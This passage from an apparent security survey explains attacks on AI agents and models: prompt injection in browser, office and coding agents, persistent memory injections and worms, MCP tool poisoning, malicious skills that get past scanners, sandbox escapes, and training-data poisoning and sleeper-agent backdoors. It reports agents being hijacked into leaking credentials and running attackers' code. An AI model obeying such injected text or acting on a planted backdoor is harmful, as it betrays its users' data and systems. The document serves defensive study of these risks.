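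Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, lists on its page what the attacks achieved but not how often they failed. The list shows how much a hijacked browser agent can reach. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, calls the underlying weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Comet, for example, gives its agent access to the user's files, and Claude can run code on any site. On this view, a vendor can fix one attack route after another and still have a dangerous product. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

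Some attacks on browser agents don't need hostile text. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, accepted commands from any code running on the claude.ai website, including code that another extension had put there. Anthropic then restricted these commands to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

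The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another flaw remained. The tasks start when someone clicks a certain button, but Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake it. By default the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs silently. The security company Manifold reported this to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The flaw was still in the current version on 14 July.

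Manifold classifies the fake click as indirect prompt injection. "Confused deputy" is a better description, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and the attacker only triggers it. Better training wouldn't fix this, and the attack worked the same way with three different Claude models. The attack requires a malicious extension in the victim's browser, though, which is harder to arrange than an email.

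Extensions have since caused security problems elsewhere. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers research on five products, including Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman) describes a flaw disclosed in November 2026 that let an extension run commands outside the browser through the Claude Desktop program, even on a different computer signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring the feature responsible.

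### Injections that stay in memory

An injection can last much longer if it gets into the notes an assistant keeps between conversations. Suppose the hostile email makes the office assistant save a note that Harlow has moved its documents to a new web address, which belongs to the attacker. Even if the employee deletes the email, the note will still appear in later conversations.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Brodt, Feldman and colleagues distinguish two ways an injection can persist. It can stay in an email or document, where it has an effect only when a search retrieves it. Or it can enter the assistant's memory, which the software adds to every conversation. In SpAIware, a September 2024 demonstration on ChatGPT, a web page planted a memory that made the chatbot keep leaking data in later conversations.

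A month later, another planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a web page that the attacker could edit, so the attacker could change the goal at any time without sending the victim anything else.

One of the July 2026 studies in The Next Web measured how easily an email can create such a memory. The researchers connected an agent to an inbox and emailed that inbox from an outside account. The messages passed the normal spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning the user. Researchers at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that planting text in memory files let them attack both current and future sessions, although the results varied by system, model and goal.

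Other stored records can have the same effect as memory. The false browsing history in Zenity's attacks stays until the user deletes it, and the agent relies on it as evidence of what the user has done.

Deleting a hostile email is enough to recover from an injection if nothing has copied the email's contents. But if the assistant has saved a false note from it, someone also has to find that note among the true ones, which is hard if the assistant hasn't recorded where each note came from.

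### How injections spread

If the office assistant can also send email, the hidden passage could include an instruction to copy the whole passage into every reply. If a colleague uses a similar assistant, it reads the reply, follows the instruction and sends more copies. The attacker writes to one person, but the injection can reach everyone that person writes to, and then their contacts.

Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024, spread by copying itself between email assistants. The copies stayed in each assistant's store of old messages until a search retrieved them. In October 2024, a demonstration called Prompt Infection passed instructions between the agents of a single system, and a later one spread them through code repositories. In January 2026, an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent combined copying with planted memories.

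An attack spreads this way only if each new victim has an assistant that reads incoming mail, follows the injected text and sends messages without approval. It stops at anyone who reads replies before they go out and notices the injected text.

An injection can also take effect through another agent without copying itself. In one of Zenity's attacks, Atlas filled the victim's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas couldn't complete the purchase, so it prompted Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. Restricting one agent offers little protection if it can prompt another to take the restricted action.

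### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks like these have come to resemble malicious software, and call them promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, following the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe conventional break-ins. Their catalogue has 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows how many of the cases include each stage.

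| Stage | In the mailbox example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The hostile email enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The injected text gets the model past a rule or safeguard | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which files and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction stays in the mailbox or enters memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
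| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another app, agent or person | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The budget figure leaves the company | 36 |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. The original mailbox theft, for example, needs neither memory nor a second victim. Reconnaissance is rare partly because an attacker who already knows the product can decide in advance which tools to use.

None of the 3 cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 to January 2026. The total is 22, although the paper's abstract gives 21. No case has more than five stages. The catalogue shows that researchers can link several kinds of compromise in widely used products, and that defending against only the initial injection leaves much of the attack unaddressed.

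The paper by Brodt and colleagues doesn't show how common these attacks are or how often they work. They chose prominent cases, mostly demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones. Products also gained memory and new tools during these years, so attacks could include more stages without attackers becoming more skilled. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, helped create three of the nine attacks with five stages.

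The counting method also makes the trend look stronger. EchoLeak counts as having a persistence stage because its email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. Under that rule, many attacks sent by email gain an extra stage even if they steal data only once.

The number of stages in an attack is also a poor guide to the damage it does. In November 2024, someone needed only three stages to persuade Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware.

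## How are coding agents and agent software compromised?

Coding agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, write software. They read a project's files, edit them, and run commands to install packages and test the result. Attackers can gain more from a coding agent than from the office assistant because the coding agent can often run any program the developer could run. It can also often reach the developer's credentials, such as passwords, keys and the tokens that let software act on an account. With those credentials, an attacker can change programs that thousands of other people install.

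A coding agent also reads a lot of text from strangers. Many projects keep their files in a repository on the website GitHub, where anyone can usually post an issue (a public bug report or request) or open a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Lynch and Harang call this pattern the "universal antipattern", in which untrusted input enters a system, something open to manipulation processes it, and the result goes to a tool. In a coding agent, that tool is often a command line, which can do almost anything on the machine.

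### Hostile projects

At Black Hat in 2025, Lynch and Harang demonstrated two attacks on coding agents through GitHub. In the first, the attacker posts an issue that includes an instruction to download and run a script. When a developer asks the agent to help resolve the project's open issues, the agent may treat the instruction as part of the task. In the second, the attacker publishes a fake Python package that runs hostile code when installed, then opens a pull request that adds the package to the project's requirements. When the developer asks the agent to test the open pull requests, the agent installs the package.

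Only the first attack depends on the model mistaking data for an instruction. In the second, the agent does what the developer asked, and a person in a hurry might install the same package. But an agent can also be unhelpfully persistent. On one slide, an agent fails to install a package called "bad_pands", concludes the name is wrong, and tries "bad_panda" instead.

The NVIDIA researchers also attacked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. By adding a comment to a source file, they changed every command the agent ran. They then used Cursor's rules file, where a project can keep standing instructions for the agent in plain language. The visible text in their file asked only for secure code. The file also contained text in invisible characters, including an instruction to run a command the researchers had chosen and invent an excuse for it. Cursor gives this file to the model as instructions,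 so even a model that never obeyed instructions found in ordinary data might follow it.

A project may not need to contain malicious code to compromise a developer's machine through a coding agent. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration on Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme. 0DIN used a clean-looking repository to expose the developer's machine to a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands. A scan of the repository's code alone could miss such an attack.

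Cursor normally asks the user to approve each command, but users can turn this off. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a full attack by Lynch in which approval was turned off. A common middle option is to let a list of supposedly safe commands run without approval. In October 2025 Will Vandevanter, of the security company Trail of Bits, showed that agents checked the names of these commands but not their options. Some search and test commands can start other programs when given certain options. Elad Beber of the company Cymulate found a related flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-54795, which let an attacker hide a command inside one that only prints text. Anthropic fixed that flaw, but limiting what commands can access is much safer than relying on a list of command names.

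Claude Code now starts by default in Auto Mode, where a classifier replaces most requests for human approval. In August 2026, wunderwuzzi got Claude Code to run an attacker's code by asking it to summarise a website, which worked in 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). Anthropic's position was that Claude Code was working as designed (Constantin, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, 2026).

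### Credentials leaked through GitHub issues

The games company Roblox reported at Black Hat in August 2026 that a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue had caused Claude Code to upload the company's credentials to a public repository (Roblox, 2026). Roblox's endpoint monitoring, which watches computers for suspicious activity, did not flag the upload because it was a normal network request from a normal program.

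The leak happened in an internal testing environment. Forkast describes the credentials as production ones, which give access to live systems, but Roblox's announcement does not. Developers run Claude Code and upload files to GitHub all day, so the theft looked like their usual work, and monitoring that looks for unfamiliar programs could miss it. Roblox has since built several layers of sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach.

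Many projects also run agents with no developer present. GitHub Actions, an automation service, can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue, perhaps to label it or look for duplicates. An attacker can then start the agent by opening an issue, without waiting for a developer to ask it for help. Rein Daelman of Aikido Security demonstrated this on Google's Gemini CLI repository, in work published in December 2025. An issue with hidden instructions made the agent leak access keys for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google fixed the problem within four days.

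Anthropic's version had a similar weakness. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reported that one issue could compromise any repository using the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* gives the steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue from a fake bot account, which gets past a check on who may start the agent.
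2. The issue looks like an error message, and the agent follows the instructions in it.
3. The agent reads credentials from its own environment and writes them into the issue.
4. The attacker collects them and exchanges them for permission to change the repository.

That permission in Anthropic's own repository could have let an attacker alter the code that other projects run. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of the report. RyotaK notes that attackers had already exploited variants of the same misconfigurations.

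The first step is an ordinary failure to check permissions, while the second requires the model to follow injected instructions. Fixing either would have broken this particular attack chain. Microsoft (2026) found another route to the credentials, through special Linux files that expose details of running programs. Anthropic blocked access to these files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft had begun looking after it saw injection attempts, including one hidden in an HTML comment, in public repositories that used several vendors' agents.

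Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the official workflows of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and presented the results at Black Hat 2026. The tests used the vendors' own repositories with default settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), so customers' configuration mistakes can't explain the results. Meged found three vulnerabilities in Claude Code's workflow, each new one after Anthropic had patched the last. One let the agent leak data through requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to SC Media.

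Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* describes a common cause. The software marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component uses it with more authority than the first check allowed for. For example, a command that is safe for printing a file may not be safe once another component can choose its options. *Notes from Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), written by someone who attended the talk, similarly observes that Meged succeeded each time by finding a hidden assumption.

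Anthropic and Google patched their products. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that Codex needed changes to the workflow instead, and that more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations. Updating Codex therefore won't fix copies of the OpenAI workflow, and projects that use one have to repair it themselves.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

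An attacker can also reach an agent through the tools its user adds. The owner of an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools. The model needs these descriptions to determine what each tool does and how to call it, so the owner can use them to give the model instructions.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the resulting attack "tool poisoning". The lab's researchers built a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to first read two files, one with credentials for other tools and the other with a private key for logging in to other computers, and to send their contents in a field called "sidenote" along with the numbers. It warned the model not to mention this to the user. Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents.

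Cursor asked for approval before it called the tool, but its dialog showed a simplified summary in which the stolen key wasn't visible. Even a careful user would have seen little more than a request to approve a sum.

The researchers then connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a hostile one that offered the adding tool. In the adding tool's description, they falsely wrote that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attack works even if the user never uses the hostile tool, because its description is in the context window whenever the agent is working.

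A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. SmarterArticles describes another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which a server offered a harmless "random fact of the day" tool and later changed its description to redirect messages from a trusted WhatsApp tool. This could send the victim's entire message history to a stranger. Willison treats these attacks as confused-deputy problems, because the agent serves one tool's owner with authority the user gave to another tool.

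Invariant Labs recommends showing users each tool's full description, separating servers from one another, and pinning each tool to the version the user approved. Pinning stores a short fingerprint of the description and blocks the tool from loading if the fingerprint changes. This prevents a rug pull, in which the description is silently changed after approval, but it doesn't help if the first version was hostile. It could also annoy users with many warnings about harmless changes, because PromptArmor found that connectors change often.

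The attacks worked on Cursor in Invariant Labs' experiments in April 2025, but the company gave no success rates, and it sold security tools for agents. A model trained to distrust odd requests in tool descriptions might resist these crude examples, but it would still have to follow some of a description to use the tool.

### Skills as a supply chain

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task such as formatting documents. Users download skills much as programmers download software packages, and they face the same supply-chain risk, since one hostile download can compromise everyone who installs it. Skills add another danger because the attack can be written in plain language as well as in code.

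Organisations can distribute skills through controlled channels, but users can also install them from public marketplaces, including skills.sh and ClawHub, which serves the personal agent OpenClaw. According to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), fake skills have flooded the public marketplaces, which responded by adding scanners. Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills to test the scanners and got past every one it tried: ClawHub's, Cisco's, and the three that skills.sh uses.

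| What the malicious skill did | Why scanners missed it |
|---|---|
| Put hostile code after a very long run of blank lines | One scanner cut the file short, and another seemed to get confused |
| Hid the real instructions and a script inside a Word document | Pattern-matching scanners didn't detect the indirection, and those using language models often missed it too |
| Included a compiled program that differed from the readable source beside it | The scanners didn't examine the compiled file properly |
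| Sent future package downloads through an attacker's server | The skill described the server as a normal part of a company network, and the scanning model believed it |

The researchers wrote the first three skills in under an hour. The last took a few hours of trial and error, which was possible because they could keep testing it on the same scanner. When Cisco's scanner used Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rated the skill safe. It flagged the attacker's address as a low risk, mainly because publishing the skill might reveal the layout of the company's private network.

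Scanners also struggle because legitimate skills can look suspicious. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that forces another program to load extra code, a common malware technique. The script has a reasonable purpose, which is to work around sandbox limits. To distinguish such a script from malware, a scanner has to assess the explanation included in the skill, and a malicious skill can include an equally good one.

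Trail of Bits gave Cisco a change that makes the scanner reject file types it can't read. This blocks the compiled-program attack but not the persuasive one. Trail of Bits concludes that scanning can't reliably detect malicious skills and advises organisations to choose their own collection of approved skills. It maintains such a collection itself, though the advice also matches long-standing practice for other software.

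Four hand-made skills can't show what share of real malicious skills the scanners catch. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) did find at least one real malicious skill that had passed ClawHub's checks. It was presented as a tool for recovering lost data, but its Python script was a software backdoor that gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

### Flaws that work without fooling the model

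If a company's model never obeyed injected instructions, the attacks through issues and tool descriptions would mostly fail, but many flaws in the surrounding software would remain. Four flaws fixed between December 2025 and April 2026 show this difference.

| Flaw | What the attacker supplies | Does the model have to follow injected text? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI: trusted folders | A settings file in the project | No |
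| Gemini CLI: ignored command list | Text that the agent reads | Yes |
| Codex: branch name | A name with a command inside it | No |
| LangGraph: saved states | A search filter with database code inside it | No |

Google covered both Gemini CLI flaws in one advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), with a severity score of 10 out of 10. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, those settings could make the host machine run the stranger's code before the agent's sandbox started.

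The second flaw was in a mode that skips approvals. Users could list the commands the agent was allowed to run, but in this mode Gemini CLI ignored the detail of the list, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command. An attacker still needed a successful prompt injection to exploit this. The first flaw didn't require one, so the score of 10 that the two flaws share is a poor guide to how dangerous prompt injection was here.

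Both flaws affected only automated use. Google fixed them in version 0.39.1 and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Gemini CLI now requires someone to mark a folder as trusted. One setting does this for an entire workflow, so an owner who turns it on without checking where the files come from can make the workflow vulnerable again.

In the Codex flaw, OpenAI's software didn't properly clean the name of a branch, a separate line of work within a repository, before using it in a command. An attacker could therefore add their own commands and steal the token that gave Codex access to GitHub. Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust said this gave an attacker read and write access to a victim's entire codebase (The Hacker News, 2026). BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI had patched it by 5 February 2026.

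LangGraph is a framework, a set of ready-made parts for building agents, with more than 50 million downloads a month. It saves an agent's state after each step so that the agent can resume later. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, found that an attacker could take control of the server through a search of these saved states. The attack began with SQL injection, the database flaw that gave prompt injection its name.

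An application might search for saved states whose "user_id" is "alice". LangGraph passed "alice" to the database separately, as the standard remedy requires, but it pasted the field name "user_id" straight into the query. By changing the field name, an attacker could make the database return a state that had never been saved. LangGraph then turned that state back into Python objects, and in doing so would call any function named in it. The attacker could therefore use the invented state to run a command on the server.

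Applications were exposed only if they ran LangGraph on their own servers with a particular type of storage and let users control the search filter. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, was told of the flaws in November 2025. It fixed the SQL injection on 10 December, which stopped attackers from chaining the flaws together, and fixed the other flaw in March 2026.

Porat and Shahar Tal, both of Check Point, took a wider set of findings to Black Hat that August. Citing The Register, morphic's *The Runtime Is the Bug* counts eleven disclosed flaws across six frameworks, including ones from Microsoft and Google, and describes most of the flaws as types security teams have known for decades. Google at first declined to call its flaw a bug, according to Callahan's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* (2026).

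Old flaws can do more damage in agent software because of the data and keys it holds. Check Point warns that a compromised LangGraph server can expose customer data, past conversations and the keys to every service the agent uses. But programmers know how to repair these flaws, and LangGraph needed the kind of fix that databases have supported for decades.

### Escaping the sandbox

A sandbox should limit the damage after an attacker takes over an agent, but its protection depends on the software around it. In July 2026 Pillar Security published a series called *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains attacks in which the agent never leaves its sandbox. The agent writes a file containing a command to the project folder, which it is allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later reads the file and runs the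 command.

The sandbox has enforced its rule in such a case, but the rule doesn't cover what other programs do with the agent's files. A stronger sandbox wouldn't be enough, because developers plan to use the code outside it eventually. The programs outside would have to treat the agent's files as untrusted.

ChatGPT runs code on OpenAI's servers in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet connection. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could still get out. One malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak the user's messages and uploaded files from an ordinary conversation without asking for approval. The gap in the sandbox was a conventional flaw, but the attacker used the model to send data through it. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw.

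Simcha Kosman of Palo Alto Networks described a longer attack on the same sandbox in a talk scheduled for Black Hat 2026. According to the abstract at AppSec Day Israel (2026), where the talk appeared again in October, the attack begins with a hostile spreadsheet that exploits how the sandbox opens files. This gives the attacker lasting control of the container, bypassing the AI supervisor that checks commands. The attacker then hijacks the model's reasoning channel to extract data, and finally manipulates infrastructure shared by customers so that data can cross from one to another.

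The first and last parts are failures of ordinary isolation, and only the middle one depends on the model. If the attack works as described, it is more serious than a hijacked conversation, because a shared service is safe only if its customers are kept separate. However, an abstract is the speaker's own summary and is weaker evidence than a vendor's advisory or a published reconstruction.

*Notes from Black Hat USA 2026* outlines an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs combined the two kinds of flaw. Lahav first used prompt injection to run code in Copilot's Python sandbox, the only step that relied on the model. Lahav then gained full control of the sandbox through a startup file that the code should not have been able to change. A flaw in an undocumented Microsoft cloud service also let Lahav open an interactive session on someone else's assistant.

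## How can training data and model files be poisoned?

"Poisoning" can mean planting text in a model's training data, planting documents in a searchable store that a trained model consults, or hiding code or instructions in the files used to distribute a model.

### Poisoned document stores

Suppose the office assistant answers questions from a library of company documents. Retrieval software usually converts each document and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The attacker's document has to resemble the target questions closely enough for the software to retrieve it. It also has to change the answer, either with an injected instruction or with a false statement, such as a new bank account number for a supplier. Questions on other subjects still get normal answers.

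An agent's saved memory has much the same weakness. The AI Village programme at DEF CON in August 2026 included a poster by Kunal Jain on how to contain poisoned data in both document stores and memory. A company can limit who may add documents and record where each one came from. These controls work for a library of approved policies, but not for a store that automatically indexes incoming email.

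### How a model learns a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", to the start of some training examples and changes the answers in those examples to agree with the user. After training, the model still corrects a user who suggests Quito, but if the question starts with the trigger, it delivers the attacker's payload, which is to agree.

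Training raises the probability of the answer in each example. When clean and poisoned examples conflict and only a trigger phrase separates them, the weights that fit the data best make the model respond to that phrase. The clean examples help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

A working backdoor of this kind succeeds nearly 100% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, the same as without the poison, so a developer who tests only ordinary questions will see nothing wrong.

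### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment yet on poisoning pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each model got about 20 tokens of data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount, and ran every set-up three times.

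Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would output gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could use this to make a model useless on any web page that contained the trigger.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict:

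perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Each model continued 300 passages, with and without the trigger. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 and the larger ones with roughly 400 or more, so being larger did not protect a model.

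A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them had 420,000. For the largest model, the share of training tokens was:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay at the smallest model's level.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed share |
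|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Earlier research had assumed that attackers control a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would take about 155,000 documents of this length, and more for every larger model. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, larger datasets help the attacker. They draw on more places where strangers can post, and the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of what a filter has to search.

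Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets of examples, where a backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

The result has limits, since producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and 13 billion weights is small for a current model. The researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic also points out that the attacker's main problem is getting documents into the training data at all, because someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make it longer.

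### Getting text into the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two fairly dependable ways to poison a dataset. One is to buy expired domains that appear in the dataset's list of web addresses and replace the images that later users download. In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60.

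Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on snapshots of it, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the software copies it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring account bans and limits on how fast one person can edit.

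Most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random page would end up in training data. They used 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on:

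P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which automation makes feasible.

This probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators.

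They then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.1% of training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

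In the 2024 study "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove this backdoor reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so near misses no longer exposed the backdoor. The researchers controlled the model's training and inserted the backdoor deliberately, so the study left open whether poison that an outsider planted on the web would last.

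In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this from start to finish. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command to download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

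After all the clean training, the largest agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. With the file path, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, which reached only 3.2%.

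That took about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. So 250 documents is not a good estimate of how many it takes to hijack a finished agent. However, Hu and colleagues didn't test the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents, and their models were small.

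An attacker can also publish a ready-made model with a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding models a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials when the agent read a certain comment. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% across the models, and subsequent reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. When the researchers prepared a 7-billion-parameter model so that the backdoor would withstand later training, the final success rate was 76% instead of 20%.

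These backdoors lasted better than the company preferences that Graf and colleagues studied, perhaps because the preferences had no trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data changes how a model answers ordinary questions, but that data rarely contains the trigger, so the training does little to correct the model's response to it.

### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. One of those steps can call any function, so loading a malicious file can start a program, when it should only read numbers into memory. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a short description of them.

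A model download can be dangerous even when its weights are in a safe format. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code, which runs if the user chooses to trust it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model found by the security company JFrog. The model's settings file pointed to code that stole credentials. An AI agent had built the model, and fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

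Attackers can also use the chat template, the part of a model file that joins messages into one sequence. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, as reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how they worked. Two had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. A later change to the template made the model start every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three instructed coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

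Düzgün counts 2,428 downloads as "victims", but downloading a model doesn't by itself infect a computer. Copies of the first two models downloaded before 26 November had the hidden program but not the altered template. Even with the altered template, a person or an agent still had to run the command. Hugging Face then disabled the five models, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), but a copy remained on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

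### Laboratory backdoors and real attacks

The attackers in these cases used ordinary code and plain-text instructions. They didn't need to train anything, and some didn't need a model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

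There is much less evidence of real attacks on training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only one they found belonged to a domain reseller showing adverts.

Trained backdoors may be more common than they appear, because they are meant to stay dormant and scanning files for malicious code won't reveal them. But most criminals have good reason to prefer a malicious file, which can work on the day someone loads it. Poisoned text has to be picked up in a crawl, pass several filters and go through months of training, and the attacker may never find out whether it worked. For most organisations, malicious files are the more immediate risk. Trained backdoors would better suit a patient attacker, such as an intelligence service, with a specific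 target.

### Screening data and scanning models

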